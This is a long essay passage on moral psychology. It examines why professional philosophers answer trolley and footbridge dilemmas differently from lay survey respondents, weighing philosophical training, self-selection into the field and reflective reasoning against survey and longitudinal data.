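Kahane suggests that philosophers may be closer to everyone else than they appear. Kant's theory condemns pushing the man, but perhaps Kant would have condemned it anyway, out of the same aversion most people feel, and developed the theory afterwards. Byrd, commenting on the exchange, suspects that philosophers often start with the verdict they want and then devise a principle to fit it. If so, the correlation of 0.42 partly reflects people choosing theories that suit their verdicts. The survey can't distinguish this from theories shaping verdicts.

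### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues presented the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire they designed to measure the part of utilitarianism that trolley cases miss. People rate their agreement with nine statements on a seven-point scale.

Four of the statements measure instrumental harm, the researchers' term for the willingness to hurt some people for the greater good. One is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it is necessary to get information that would stop a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five measure impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone. One of these is that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency, and another is that people should care equally about the well-being of everyone on the planet.

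A consistent utilitarian should agree with both sets of statements, but Kahane and colleagues found that the two attitudes were largely independent in the general population. People with more empathic concern tended to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, while people with stronger psychopathic traits tended to be more accepting of instrumental harm.

Among moral philosophers, by contrast, the two attitudes were closely associated. Those who accepted harming some people for the greater good also tended to think that we owe a great deal to strangers. This is good evidence that philosophers' attitudes are related in the way a theory would predict, and that laypeople's mostly are not.

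To compare how utilitarian philosophers and the public are, we would need each group's average score on each part of the utilitarianism scale. A closer association between the two attitudes among philosophers is not evidence that they are more utilitarian, because two attitudes can be closely associated in a group whose members mostly reject both, as long as the few who accept one also accept the other.

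### Whether the gap runs the same way elsewhere

The gap between philosophers' and other people's answers disappears in some comparisons, and in others its direction depends on the details of the question. This suggests that philosophers have no general leaning for or against sacrificing one person for several, since such a leaning should push their answers in the same direction across cases.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman made the most useful comparison, because they gave philosophers and non-philosophers the same texts. They recruited about 270 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy and about 670 with at least a master's degree in another field. Matching the groups on education removes one obvious difference between philosophers and visitors to a website, but it also means that neither group resembles the general public.

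Participants rated the switch case, the loop case and two versions of the footbridge case, along with similar stories about a motorboat, a hospital and a burning building. In the usual footbridge version, the bystander pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack off the bridge. In the other, which the researchers called Drop, the bystander flips a switch that opens a trapdoor under the hiker. The bystander in Drop still uses the hiker's body as a means, but doesn't push him. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad.

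The two groups' average ratings were very similar. Across all participants, the averages ranged only from 4.0 for the switch case to 4.4 for pushing the hiker. 63% of the philosophers and 58% of the others gave all four cases the same rating. With groups of this size, sampling error could explain the difference, although philosophers might really be up to about 12 percentage points more likely to rate the cases alike.

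These philosophers seem to distinguish the cases less than those in the 2020 survey did, probably in part because of the scale. Someone who thinks both acts are terrible choices in a terrible situation might rate each of them 4 but, if asked what one ought to do, still say to turn the trolley and leave the man alone. So the similar averages are strong evidence that philosophers and other highly educated people rate these acts alike, but weaker evidence that the two groups would agree about what to do.

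Among both philosophers and other people, 83% rated the switch and loop cases the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who said yes, only 18% rated the loop case worse than the switch case. Some of the rest may deny that the death on the loop is a means. It seems more likely that many accepted the principle but did not apply it, though the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

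The one clear difference was that philosophers were more likely to rate pushing the hiker and dropping him through the trapdoor the same (83%, compared with 73% of the public). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of comparisons the researchers made. Philosophers may have picked up from Thomson the idea that a shove has no moral importance of its own, or reached it themselves. Either way, the two groups differ in what they count as morally relevant. Since people could rate the two acts the same by condemning both or by accepting both, this finding doesn't show whether philosophers are more or less willing than the public to sacrifice the hiker.

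Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich (2013) found that the direction of the difference between philosophers and laypeople can depend on who does the killing. They used the switch case and a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a traveller, Jim, who comes upon a captain about to have a group of captives shot. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will let the others go. Some participants judged what Jim should do, and others imagined being in his place. Laypeople were more willing to endorse the killing when someone else would do it, while philosophers were more willing when they would do it themselves. Two studies that each used a different version would therefore have reported opposite differences between the groups.

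Whose act is being judged can't be the main reason for the differences between the lay surveys. The Moral Machine's visitors and Hauser and colleagues' volunteers were all judging someone else's act, yet many of the visitors accepted the push and very few of the volunteers did.

Surveys of bioethicists, who study the ethics of medicine and research, allow a comparison beyond the trolley cases. Bioethicists come from philosophy, medicine, law and other fields, so they are only a partial stand-in for philosophers. In *Bioethicists Today*, Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024) surveyed 824 of them in the United States on topics including abortion, medical aid in dying and the allocation of scarce resources. The moral theories they favoured predicted their views on particular issues, as philosophers' moral theories predicted their verdicts on the footbridge case.

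Bioethicists' views also differed from the American public's. They were more likely to think abortion permissible, but less likely to think it permissible to pay organ donors. Payment might save lives by increasing the supply of organs, so we would expect a group that cared mainly about the number of lives saved to support it more than the public does. The bioethicists' reluctance suggests that other concerns, perhaps about exploiting the poor, matter more to them than to the public.

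None of this bears directly on sacrificial dilemmas. One survey question asked at which age it is most important to prevent someone from dying, which is similar to the choices doctors face in triage. But choosing whom to rescue is different from killing one person to rescue others, and most people who would never push the man off the footbridge still accept that doctors sometimes have to choose whom to treat.

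Some of the bioethicists' disagreement with the public may also come from their backgrounds rather than their expertise. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in its summary of the survey that bioethicists are less diverse than the American population, and even than people in other academic disciplines. *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public* (2024), a commentary on the survey, points out that bioethicists' views also differ from those of clinicians, so medical knowledge alone does not explain them.

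## The case that philosophical training changes verdicts

Philosophical training might change verdicts through skill or through socialisation. The skill explanation is that studying philosophy teaches people to see which features of a case matter. A philosopher with this skill would notice that the man on the footbridge is a means of stopping the trolley and ask whether that is important, and she would ignore irrelevant details, such as how vividly the story describes his fall. The socialisation explanation is that students learn which answers the profession accepts. They read that the bystander may turn the trolley but may not push the man, hear their teachers take this for granted, and come to agree.

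Whether philosophical training improves students' judgment or only teaches them which answers are accepted, their verdicts should change while they study, probably towards the majority view among philosophers. Better judgment should also bring their verdicts nearer the truth. There is no reason to expect this of students who adopt an answer only because it is accepted, since they would have adopted the opposite answer just as readily if philosophers had favoured it.

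Students who have only absorbed answers should change their verdicts only on cases that came up in class, so movement towards the textbook isn't enough to show that they have gained a general skill. A better test is whether they also start to judge some untaught cases differently, as someone with a general skill should.

### Whether practice could produce a skill

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks we should presume that professional analytic philosophers are substantially more skilled at thought experiments than laypeople. People who share this view often compare philosophers with physicists, whose hunches about physics are better than other people's. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen considers an objection from Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues, who point out that experts in many other fields get clear and immediate feedback when they make a mistake. Chess players who misjudge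 a position find out when they lose the game, but philosophers get no such feedback on their verdicts about the switch case.

Kauppinen agrees that the comparison with science doesn't settle the matter, but still defends the skill form. On his account, philosophers are good at judging a case alongside related cases and the theories it is meant to test, and they revise their first verdicts when principles or colleagues give them reason to. He doesn't expect them to judge a single case out of context better than anyone else. This account of how philosophers work is plausible, but it makes the skill hard to detect, since an experiment that shows people isolated cases would miss it.

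Another difficulty is that philosophers already know the famous cases. Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that philosophers and laypeople therefore face different tasks when they read the same text. A philosopher who reads the footbridge case may report a verdict she settled on years ago, and her answer would look the same whether she reached it by careful thought or took it from a textbook. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by following students over time and questioning them before and after they encounter a case.

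### The Warsaw students

A team at the University of Warsaw ran a study of this kind, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous covered in October 2023 in *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* The team followed 226 undergraduates who had begun degrees in philosophy or cognitive science in 2017 or 2018. The cognitive science students served as a control group, since any change that came from growing older or from university in general should appear in both groups.

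The students judged the same ten well-known philosophical cases up to seven times over three and a half years, each time rating their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers counted the rating as positive for yes and negative for no, so scores on each case could range from −5 to +5.

The clearest changes were in two cases about knowledge. In the first, a Gettier case, someone has good reason to believe something true but is right only by luck. For example, a man believes that his friend drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that she now drives a different American car. Most students in both groups denied from the start that such a person has knowledge. After a semester in which the philosophy students discussed Gettier cases in detail, their average score moved about 2.3 points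 further towards denial than the control group's.

In the second case, a man looks at a real barn in an area full of fake ones. At first, both groups tended to say he knew he was seeing a barn. After the same semester, the philosophy students reversed their answer, but the control group did not.

A third case about knowledge, which the course did not cover, changed much less. The philosophy students' answers changed significantly on six of the ten cases, but some of these changes were small or temporary, and some went against the textbook answer. The researchers concluded that students had mostly adopted specific beliefs their teachers endorsed, often without much deliberation, because they had to know the standard reading of each case for class. They also thought it plausible that professional philosophers have no special skill at judging cases.

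The lack of change in the third case is weaker evidence against skill than it seems. In that case, a device implanted in a man's head, which he doesn't know about, gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Because the device is reliable, his beliefs aren't true by luck. A student who had learned from the Gettier case that luck is incompatible with knowledge would have no reason to change her mind about him, even if she understood the argument perfectly well.

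None of the ten cases was a sacrificial dilemma. The closest was another of Thomson's cases, in which a person is connected to a famous violinist who will die if the two are disconnected. Thomson thought the person has no duty to stay connected. The philosophy students moved away from her answer during their compulsory ethics course and had moved back by the next semester. This doesn't fit the idea that students absorb textbook answers. The researchers suspect that ethics teachers are more likely to encourage students to challenge the consensus, while epistemology teachers, who have a firmer consensus to teach, explain why it is right. If so, the best evidence for socialisation comes from epistemology, which is taught differently from ethics.

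The most common objection in the comments on the Daily Nous post was that undergraduates are not professional philosophers. One of the researchers replied that several defenders of philosophical expertise, including Williamson, think some of it develops during undergraduate study, but accepted that people should not generalise the results too far. That is a fair reply to those defenders, but people who become philosophers go on to spend years inventing cases and attacking other people's, which is quite unlike learning about cases for an exam, and a skill might develop only then. The cognitive scientists in the control group also took about 150 hours of compulsory philosophy, which could have hidden some effects of training, whether from skill or from socialisation.

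### Classes that change moral opinions

Experiments on real moral controversies show that teaching can change people's opinions quickly. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, split 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a related video. The other group did the same for charitable giving. In a later anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

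The researchers also obtained receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other group. So at least some of the students were not just telling their teachers what they wanted to hear.

But these students may have been following their teachers rather than the argument. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, and some of them said so in class. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) used assistants with a variety of diets and showed footage of factory farms to only half of the classes. The share of students who thought that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% before the classes to 54% a few days afterwards, with no difference between those who had seen the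 film and those who had not. The change doesn't seem to require vivid images or a uniformly vegetarian staff. The remaining possible causes are the article and the discussion, which includes social pressure as well as arguments.

Opinions on meat are probably easier to change than verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas. The researchers chose the topic partly because students' views on it vary and are probably unstable, and partly because philosophers who write about it largely agree, so any change should go in one direction. The students had no assigned reading on the other side. They may also have learned new facts about farming, whereas a trolley case states the relevant facts in a few lines. A typical class on the trolley problem covers arguments on both sides, so there is no reason to expect all the students' views to shift in the same direction.

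Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, studied a course that did present both sides. They compared 137 students who took the course, an introduction to moral philosophy at Princeton, with 62 students who did not. At the start and end of the semester, both groups rated issues such as abortion, the death penalty and immigration restrictions on a seven-point scale. The philosophy students' views changed by about a quarter of a point more per issue than the other students' views, and the philosophy students were more likely to switch sides. The two groups had started with similar opinions and similar attitudes to reasoning, so the course probably didn't just attract people who change their minds easily.

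This is good evidence that studying moral philosophy changes people's moral views, but it doesn't show that those views converge. The researchers measured how far each opinion moved, regardless of direction. If two students swapped positions on abortion, both would count as having changed, although the class would be no closer to any accepted answer.

In the study, students who came to rely less on intuition tended to change their views more. Those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident in their views, but were no more likely to change them. If philosophy courses similarly led people to distrust their revulsion at pushing the man off the footbridge, one might expect philosophers to push him more often than laypeople do. The evidence does not clearly support this prediction, since philosophers are more willing to push than the volunteers of 2003 were, but less willing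 than the Moral Machine's visitors. Oktar and colleagues avoided trolley cases because they thought earlier research, with its artificial scenarios and brief interventions, had not given deliberation a fair chance.

These experiments show that a philosophy course could change verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas enough to matter, but none shows that it does. One week on the ethics of meat produced a difference of 14 percentage points, not far short of the roughly 20 that may separate philosophers from the Moral Machine's visitors on the footbridge dilemma. Verdicts on the dilemmas can change, since about a third of Tamura and colleagues' participants reversed theirs after reading one short counterargument.

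### What students of other subjects do with the trolley

In *Academic Background and Moral Decision-Making*, Dzionek-Kozłowska, Gryl and colleagues (2025) put the switch case itself to 1,084 students in other fields at three institutions in Łódź, Poland. Students of medicine and health, and those of national security and military studies, were more willing than others to turn the trolley. Economics students were not more willing, and nor were non-economics students who had taken some economics. The researchers had expected economics students to be more willing because their courses teach them to think about maximising utility.

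The result for economics suggests that people can learn a way of reasoning in class without applying it to trolley problems. The result for medicine is harder to interpret. Medical students may have learned to think about saving as many patients as possible, or people who already thought that way may have chosen medicine. A survey at a single point in time can't distinguish these explanations.

Dzionek-Kozłowska and colleagues also describe earlier studies that compared beginners with more advanced students. In one, first-year economics students were more willing than first-year sociology students to make the sacrifice, but advanced students in the two fields did not differ. In another, advanced law students gave more deontological answers than first-years did. If these are effects of training, it removed the initial difference between economics and sociology students and moved law students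 away from sacrifice. But the beginners and the advanced students were different people, and some of the beginners would have dropped out before the later years.

### Philosophers who answered twice

Some philosophers answered both the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys, which lets us see how the same people's views changed. The survey team measured this change with a figure they call swing. They first calculate an answer's relative strength, which is the percentage of people who chose only that answer minus the average percentage for all the main answers to the question. Swing is the change in relative strength between the two surveys.

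In 2009, for example, 74.8% of the group chose "switch" and 6.2% chose "don't switch", an average of 40.5%. The relative strength of "don't switch" was therefore 6.2 − 40.5 = −34.3. By 2020 it had risen to about −28.4, a swing of 5.9 points. With only two main answers, the swing is half the change in the gap between them, so it doesn't mean that 5.9% of the group changed sides.

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 | Swing |
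|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 74.8% | 67.4% | −5.9 |
| Don't switch | 6.2% | 10.7% | +5.9 |
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% | −4.0 |
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% | −0.4 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% | +4.4 |

The swing towards "don't switch" involved few people. The published percentages fit a group of 337, in which opponents of switching would have increased from 21 to 36 and supporters would have fallen from 252 to 227. Chance probably also exaggerated this swing, because it was the largest of many.

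These people were already working in philosophy departments in 2009, so we can't use their answers to determine how their original training affected them. The group also moved away from the majority view, which is not what we would expect from socialisation.

The new answer format may have produced a small swing, but it would not explain why more people chose "don't switch". The 2020 survey made it easier to accept or reject each answer separately, which may have drawn some people away from the two main answers. Because most of the group had favoured switching, "switch" would have lost more people than "don't switch". But the share of people outside the two main answers rose by only 2.9 points, and if they had left both sides in proportion, the swing would have been about 1.2 points. In comparable departments, PhilPapers even recorded a fall in the share who accepted a combination of views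 on the case, from 2.8% to 0.6%.

The footbridge question is a much better explanation. It was added in 2020, and some philosophers saw it before the switch case. Among all respondents who picked a side, about 78% of those who saw the footbridge first favoured switching, compared with 89% of those who did not. (One of the survey team's tables reverses these two figures, but their text and a more detailed breakdown support the order given here.) If half of the philosophers who answered both surveys saw the footbridge first and reacted like everyone else, this would have lowered the group's support for switching by about 6 points. Their support fell from 92% to 86%, counting only those who picked a side. The new question could therefore account for the whole change, without anyone having reconsidered the ethics of turning the trolley. The survey team could check this by looking only at the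 repeat respondents who saw the switch case first.

Thomson's change of mind is the other obvious candidate. Her paper *Turning the Trolley* came out in 2008, so its argument had plenty of time to spread between the two surveys. Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a philosophy blog, quotes her comparing the bystander to someone who wants to send money to Oxfam but steals it from another person because she doesn't feel like giving her own. Thomson thought the theft was pretty bad, and that a bystander who could turn the trolley onto himself but turns it onto a stranger does something much worse, because the stranger dies. If she was right that turning the trolley is also wrong when the bystander can't sacrifice himself, we no longer have to explain why one may turn the trolley but not push the man. Kamm (2024) explains that the moral distinction between killing and letting die might then be enough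 to eliminate the problem.

There is little sign that Thomson's argument persuaded many philosophers. Kauppinen still describes philosophers as generally agreeing that turning the trolley is permissible, and names Thomson's paper as the most notable exception. Simkulet (2023), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, criticises the paper and directs readers to an earlier critique. Among philosophers who saw the switch case first in the 2020 survey, about 89% of those who picked a side favoured switching, compared with 90% in the first survey in 2009. If Thomson had persuaded a noticeable share of the profession, that figure should have fallen more. The comparison is rough because the 2020 survey covered a wider range of departments, and Thomson may well have convinced a few people.

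The move away from consequentialism needs a different explanation. The survey team found no statistically significant order effect between the footbridge question and the one about moral theories. The new format probably explains only a little of the swing, unless consequentialists were especially likely to use it to endorse a second theory. So some of these philosophers may really have changed their minds, perhaps because of arguments they encountered after 2009. The rest of the profession does not seem to have moved with them, since the swing in comparable departments was only about half a point.

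## The case that philosophy attracts people who already judge differently

Philosophers could judge sacrificial dilemmas differently from the public even if studying philosophy never changed anyone's verdict. People who would push the man off the footbridge might be more likely than others to take up philosophy, or less likely to give it up, and the profession would then contain a larger share of them than the public does. The same could instead be true of people who find pushing repellent.

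### How a filter changes the average

Suppose 20% of the public would push the man, and these people are twice as likely as everyone else to become philosophers. In a town of 10,000 people, 2,000 would push and 8,000 would not. If 2% of those who would push and 1% of those who would not become philosophers, the town has 40 philosophers who would push and 80 who would not. So 33% of its philosophers would push, even though none of them has changed their answer since school.

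The general rule is simplest in terms of odds. In this example, the odds that a member of the public would push are 1 to 4, and the odds that a philosopher would push are 1 to 2. If people who would push are *k* times as likely as others to become philosophers, then:

- Odds among philosophers = *k* × odds among the public

We can use this rule to calculate how strong a filter would have to be to produce the gaps between the surveys. Among the Moral Machine's visitors, 51% would push, compared with 28% of philosophers. If those visitors represent the public, people who reject pushing would have to be about 2.7 times as likely as others to become philosophers. If Hauser and colleagues' volunteers represent the public, people who accept pushing would instead have to be about 3.2 times as likely as others to become philosophers. The Japanese participants answered so much like philosophers that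 no filter is needed. There is also little for a filter to explain in the switch case.

A factor of 2.7 could build up gradually as people choose a major, apply to graduate school, look for a first job and then look for a permanent one. If those who reject pushing were only 1.28 times as likely as others to get through each stage, they would be 2.7 times as likely to get through all four. The difference between first-year economics and sociology students suggests that subjects may well attract people with different verdicts.

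Philosophy departments don't ask applicants about the footbridge dilemma, so a filter would probably have to work through some other trait, such as a taste for abstract puzzles. This indirectness makes the filter much weaker. Suppose that half the public have this taste, and that 25% of them would push, compared with 15% of everyone else. Suppose also that the taste doubles a person's chance of becoming a philosopher. Two-thirds of philosophers would then have it, but only 21.7% of philosophers would push, compared with 20% of the public. Even if every philosopher had the taste, the figure would rise only to 25%.

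To explain a gap of around 20 points, selection into philosophy would have to favor people who already give the verdict, people with a trait very closely tied to it, or people with many traits that each make it more likely. Showing that philosophers are unusual people is therefore not enough.

### What philosophy students are like when they start

Philosophers seem to be more reflective than other people. In *Philosophical Temperament*, Livengood, Sytsma and colleagues (2010) studied more than 4,000 philosophers and non-philosophers and found this difference even after accounting for level of education. Psychologists usually measure reflectiveness with a reflection test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer.

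Controlling for education rules out the possibility that philosophers do well only because they spent longer at university. But a philosophy graduate and a chemistry graduate may already have differed at eighteen, and they have studied different things since. We can't tell from a test they take afterwards which of these explains the difference in their scores. Higher scores among people with doctorates in philosophy than among those with bachelor's degrees in it wouldn't settle the question, because the less reflective students may have left. Livengood and colleagues raise this question and recommend a study that follows people over time.

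Testing students before they have learned any philosophy can bring us closer to an answer. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) gave a short reflection test to 157 students in the first week of an introductory course at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In one of the four puzzles, a farmer has 15 sheep and all but 8 die, which leaves 8, not 7. The students gave more correct answers than American adults at any level of education, including those with graduate degrees. Prinzing and Vazquez suspect that philosophers' greater reflectiveness is mostly or entirely due to who chooses philosophy.

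That may be going too far, because the comparison was with American adults in general, not with students in other first-year courses at the same university. Chapel Hill is hard to get into, so its admissions process may explain much of the difference. Most students in an introductory course also don't become philosophers. And on general questionnaires about open-mindedness and intellectual humility, the students scored about the same as other people.

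Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) had much better data for *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*. They analysed the records of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The records included scores on the SAT, which students take before college, and, for some students, answers to a questionnaire about habits such as curiosity and intellectual rigour.

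Each additional standard deviation on the verbal part of the SAT raised a student's odds of majoring in philosophy by 57%, while the mathematics score made no significant difference. If verbal scores roughly follow a bell curve, future philosophy majors were about 0.45 standard deviations ahead of other students at the same college before their first class. Each additional standard deviation on the questionnaire about habits raised the odds of majoring in philosophy by 34%.

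But selection did not account for all of philosophy majors' advantage. After adjusting for SAT scores, they averaged 573 on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate school entry test, compared with 540 for other students. On the LSAT, the law school entry test, they averaged 157, compared with 155. They also reported better intellectual habits at the end of college than other students who had given similar reports at the start. Prinzing and Vazquez checked whether these results arose because only the strongest philosophy majors take the tests, and found no sign of it. They acknowledge that the SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so some of the LSAT advantage could have been there from the start.

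The evidence on reasoning ability supports both selection and training, but we can't assume the same holds for moral verdicts. Someone with a high verbal score may be better at defending a verdict without being more likely to hold a particular one. The taste for puzzles also shows how little effect a loosely related trait can have on verdicts.

In Oktar and colleagues' study, students starting their first philosophy course held much the same moral opinions as the comparison group. This is evidence against the idea that people with unusual moral views are especially likely to take introductory philosophy, but it is weaker evidence about the few who go on to become philosophers.

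### Temperament within the profession

The philosopher William James called the history of philosophy largely a "clash of human temperaments", and thought temperament influences philosophers more strongly than the arguments they give. Yaden and Anderson, in *The psychology of philosophy*, tested this idea on 314 professional philosophers, mostly professors, with some postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. They answered the 30 questions of the first PhilPapers survey, which included the switch case, and filled in questionnaires about their personality, well-being, interest in numbers and life experiences.

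The results gave James little support. After adjusting for the number of correlations they tested, Yaden and Anderson found no philosophical view linked to any of the five main personality traits, or to age, gender, income or ethnicity. They cite an earlier study by Holtzman, which found that people with philosophy doctorates who scored higher on neuroticism answered the trolley problem differently.

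Yaden and Anderson's failure to find links between personality and verdicts makes a strong link unlikely, but leaves room for modest ones. Because they checked each trait against 70 possible answers, they set a very strict standard to avoid mistaking coincidences for discoveries. In a sample of 314, only correlations of about 0.19 or more can meet it. They also measured each trait with just two questions, and a rough measure makes a real correlation look smaller. Byrd's *Great Minds do not Think Alike* did find that personality helps to predict philosophers' views.

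As predicted, they did find a link between consequentialism and interest in numbers, such as finding the tables and graphs in a newspaper helpful (correlation 0.22). Philosophers who favoured virtue ethics tended to be less interested in numbers (−0.25). However, consequentialists did not rate themselves noticeably better at arithmetic or do noticeably better on the reflection test.

It is tempting to conclude that people who like numbers come to philosophy, become consequentialists and end up willing to push the man. But each step in this chain is weak. If liking numbers affected verdicts on the footbridge only by way of consequentialism, which has a correlation of 0.42 with pushing, its own correlation with pushing would be about 0.22 × 0.42, or 0.09. Nor is it clear that philosophy attracts people who like numbers in the first place, since students' mathematics scores did not predict whether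 they chose it. (A student can enjoy numbers without being good at them, so this isn't conclusive.)

A philosopher might instead become interested in statistics because she is already a consequentialist. Commenting on Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers' Views?*, Gene Witmer pointed out that if consequences are what matter in ethics, one has to care about measuring them. Yaden and Anderson accept that their data can't show whether the interest in statistics or the consequentialism came first.

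The same problem arises in the switch case, where philosophers in the analytic tradition, the dominant style of philosophy in English-speaking countries, were more likely to favour turning the trolley (a correlation of 0.23). Analytic departments may attract people who already favour turning it, or may teach their students to favour it. Philosophers from other traditions may also be quicker to reject the question, which would produce a correlation even if they were no more opposed to turning the trolley.

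More basically, a survey of philosophers can't do much to confirm or refute the self-selection explanation because it compares philosophers with one another, whereas the explanation is about how they differ from everyone else. A trait that nearly all philosophers share could be the reason they differ from the public and yet not predict any differences among them. Similarly, height has a lot to do with who becomes a professional basketball player, even though it may be a poor guide to which professionals score the most points.

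### Whether intuitions drive women out of philosophy

The most detailed proposal about how a filter might work comes from a debate about why so few philosophers are women. Daily Nous' *Women in Philosophy* (2021) quotes a report according to which women make up only about a third of academic philosophers, mainly because they make up about a third of the students who choose the major or stay after introductory classes. From then until the step to full professor, women probably stay at about the same rate as men, at least in North America.

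Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich suggested that differences in intuition might partly explain the gender gap in philosophy. When a teacher describes a thought experiment and treats one answer as obvious, students who see the case differently may decide that they have no talent for philosophy and drop it. If women disagree with the teacher's answer more often than men do, more women than men will leave. Buckwalter and Stich cited data in which men and women gave different answers to some well-known thought experiments. Their explanation would also fit a drop in the share of women after introductory classes, where most students first meet such cases.

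Toni Adleberg, Morgan Thompson and Eddy Nahmias tried to reproduce the gender differences in intuitions and mostly could not. They concluded that intuitions are unlikely to play a significant part in driving women out of philosophy. Yaden and Anderson cite the trio's 2015 paper among several that found broadly consistent answers to cases about knowledge across culture, class and gender. These results seriously weaken the proposal as a general account of why women leave, because a filter on intuitions will remove men and women at the same rate if they mostly have the same intuitions.

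Men in the profession, however, are more willing than women both to turn the trolley and to push the man off the footbridge. On the most likely reading of PhilPeople's figures, 28% of the men and 15% of the women would push him, counting the undecided as not pushing. Being a man correlates only weakly with accepting the sacrifice in PhilPeople's data, at 0.10 for the footbridge and 0.14 for the switch. Both correlations are too weak to have met Yaden and Anderson's standard, so the two surveys don't conflict.

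These differences don't fit the proposed filter well. If philosophy had driven out most people with unorthodox intuitions, the women who stayed should answer much as the men do. Perhaps the difference was once larger and the filter removed only part of it, but we would need the verdicts of the women who left to know. The two cases should also have opposite effects. The textbook answers are to turn the trolley but not to push the man, and women in philosophy are less favorable than men to both actions. If women students resemble them, a teacher who treated the textbook answers as obvious would discourage more women than men with the switch case and more men than women with the footbridge.

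If half of all philosophers were women, and the additional women answered like those already in the profession, about 21% of philosophers would push instead of 25%, and about 72% would turn the trolley instead of 76%. These 4-point shifts are much smaller than the gaps between the surveys. The shortage of women also can't explain why philosophers are less willing to push than the Moral Machine's visitors, because it makes the profession more willing to push.

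### Recording verdicts before people enter

A decisive study would ask people about the switch and footbridge cases before they had studied any philosophy, and ask them again after some had become philosophers. If self-selection explains the difference, the future philosophers would already answer differently from everyone else the first time, and their answers would change little afterwards. If training explains it, their answers would be like everyone else's at first and diverge later.

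Some existing data come close to what is needed. Oktar and colleagues and the Warsaw team both questioned students early enough, but neither team asked about a sacrificial dilemma or followed the students into the profession. The records that Prinzing and Vazquez used cover far more people, but they contain test scores and reports of intellectual habits, not moral judgments.

A new study would need to be very large because few students choose philosophy. In Prinzing and Vazquez's data, about one student in 134 majored in it, so researchers would have to survey about 67,000 new students to get 500 philosophy majors. Setting up a new survey of that size would be expensive, but adding two questions to one that colleges already give their new students would be cheap.

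Suppose 51% of new students would push, and a filter of 1.28 at each of four stages accounts for the whole difference between them and philosophers. After the first stage, the choice of major, about 45% of future philosophy majors would push. A sample of 500 majors could probably detect that 6-point difference, but might miss a smaller one.

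## The case that reflection produces the difference

Philosophers score higher than other people on reflection tests, so they may judge sacrificial dilemmas differently because they are more willing to question their first reactions. Anyone could do the same with enough time and motivation. But reflection can explain a gap between philosophers and the public only if it changes people's verdicts, mostly in the same direction. The psychologist Joshua Greene has the best-known theory of which direction that is.

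### Greene's two kinds of thinking

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, describes Greene's dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, effortless, unconscious thinking from slow, effortful, conscious thinking. Greene holds that people typically reach verdicts that are easiest to defend by appealing to rights and duties when they think quickly, and by weighing good and bad consequences when they think slowly.

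Greene uses this to explain why people treat the switch and footbridge cases differently. The thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong automatic aversion that slower reasoning rarely overrides. The thought of throwing a switch sets off little or none, so more people decide by the number of lives saved.

If philosophers also reason more than other people, they should override the aversion more often. Suppose the footbridge case triggers the aversion in 90% of people, and everyone who doesn't feel it would push. If reasoning overrides the aversion in a tenth of the laypeople who feel it, 19% of the public would push: 10% who never felt it and 9% who overcame it. If reasoning overrides it in three-tenths of the philosophers who feel it, 37% of philosophers would push. Now suppose the switch case triggers the aversion in 20% of people. With the same rates of overriding, 82% of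 the public and 86% of philosophers would turn the trolley.

So the theory predicts that philosophers will be clearly more willing than the public to push the man, but only slightly more willing to turn the trolley. The surveys fit the switch prediction reasonably well, but whether they fit the footbridge prediction depends on which lay sample we use.

Of the philosophers who picked a side, 72% reject pushing, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. If the aversion arises in 90% of philosophers, as in the example, reasoning has overcome it in only one in five of those people, though many have known the case for years.

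A defender of Greene can fairly reply that the theory predicts only a difference between groups, not how often reasoning overrides the emotional response. The philosophers' 28% would be high if the figure for a representative sample of the public were 15%, and none of the surveys rules that out. But if slow thinking tends to favour pushing, we still need to know why most philosophers oppose it after thinking about it at length.

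Perhaps philosophers use their reasoning to defend the aversion instead of questioning it. This would explain the 72%, but it would undermine the prediction that those who reason more will push more.

### Why more thought might mean less pushing

A simpler possibility is that people also find good reasons not to push when they reflect. Byrd, in *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* (2021), takes reflection to mean stepping back from a first response and consciously reconsidering it. Reflection in this sense could lead to either answer. A woman whose first response is to push, because five is more than one, might notice on reflection that she would be using the man's body as a tool, and that she would condemn a surgeon who did the same.

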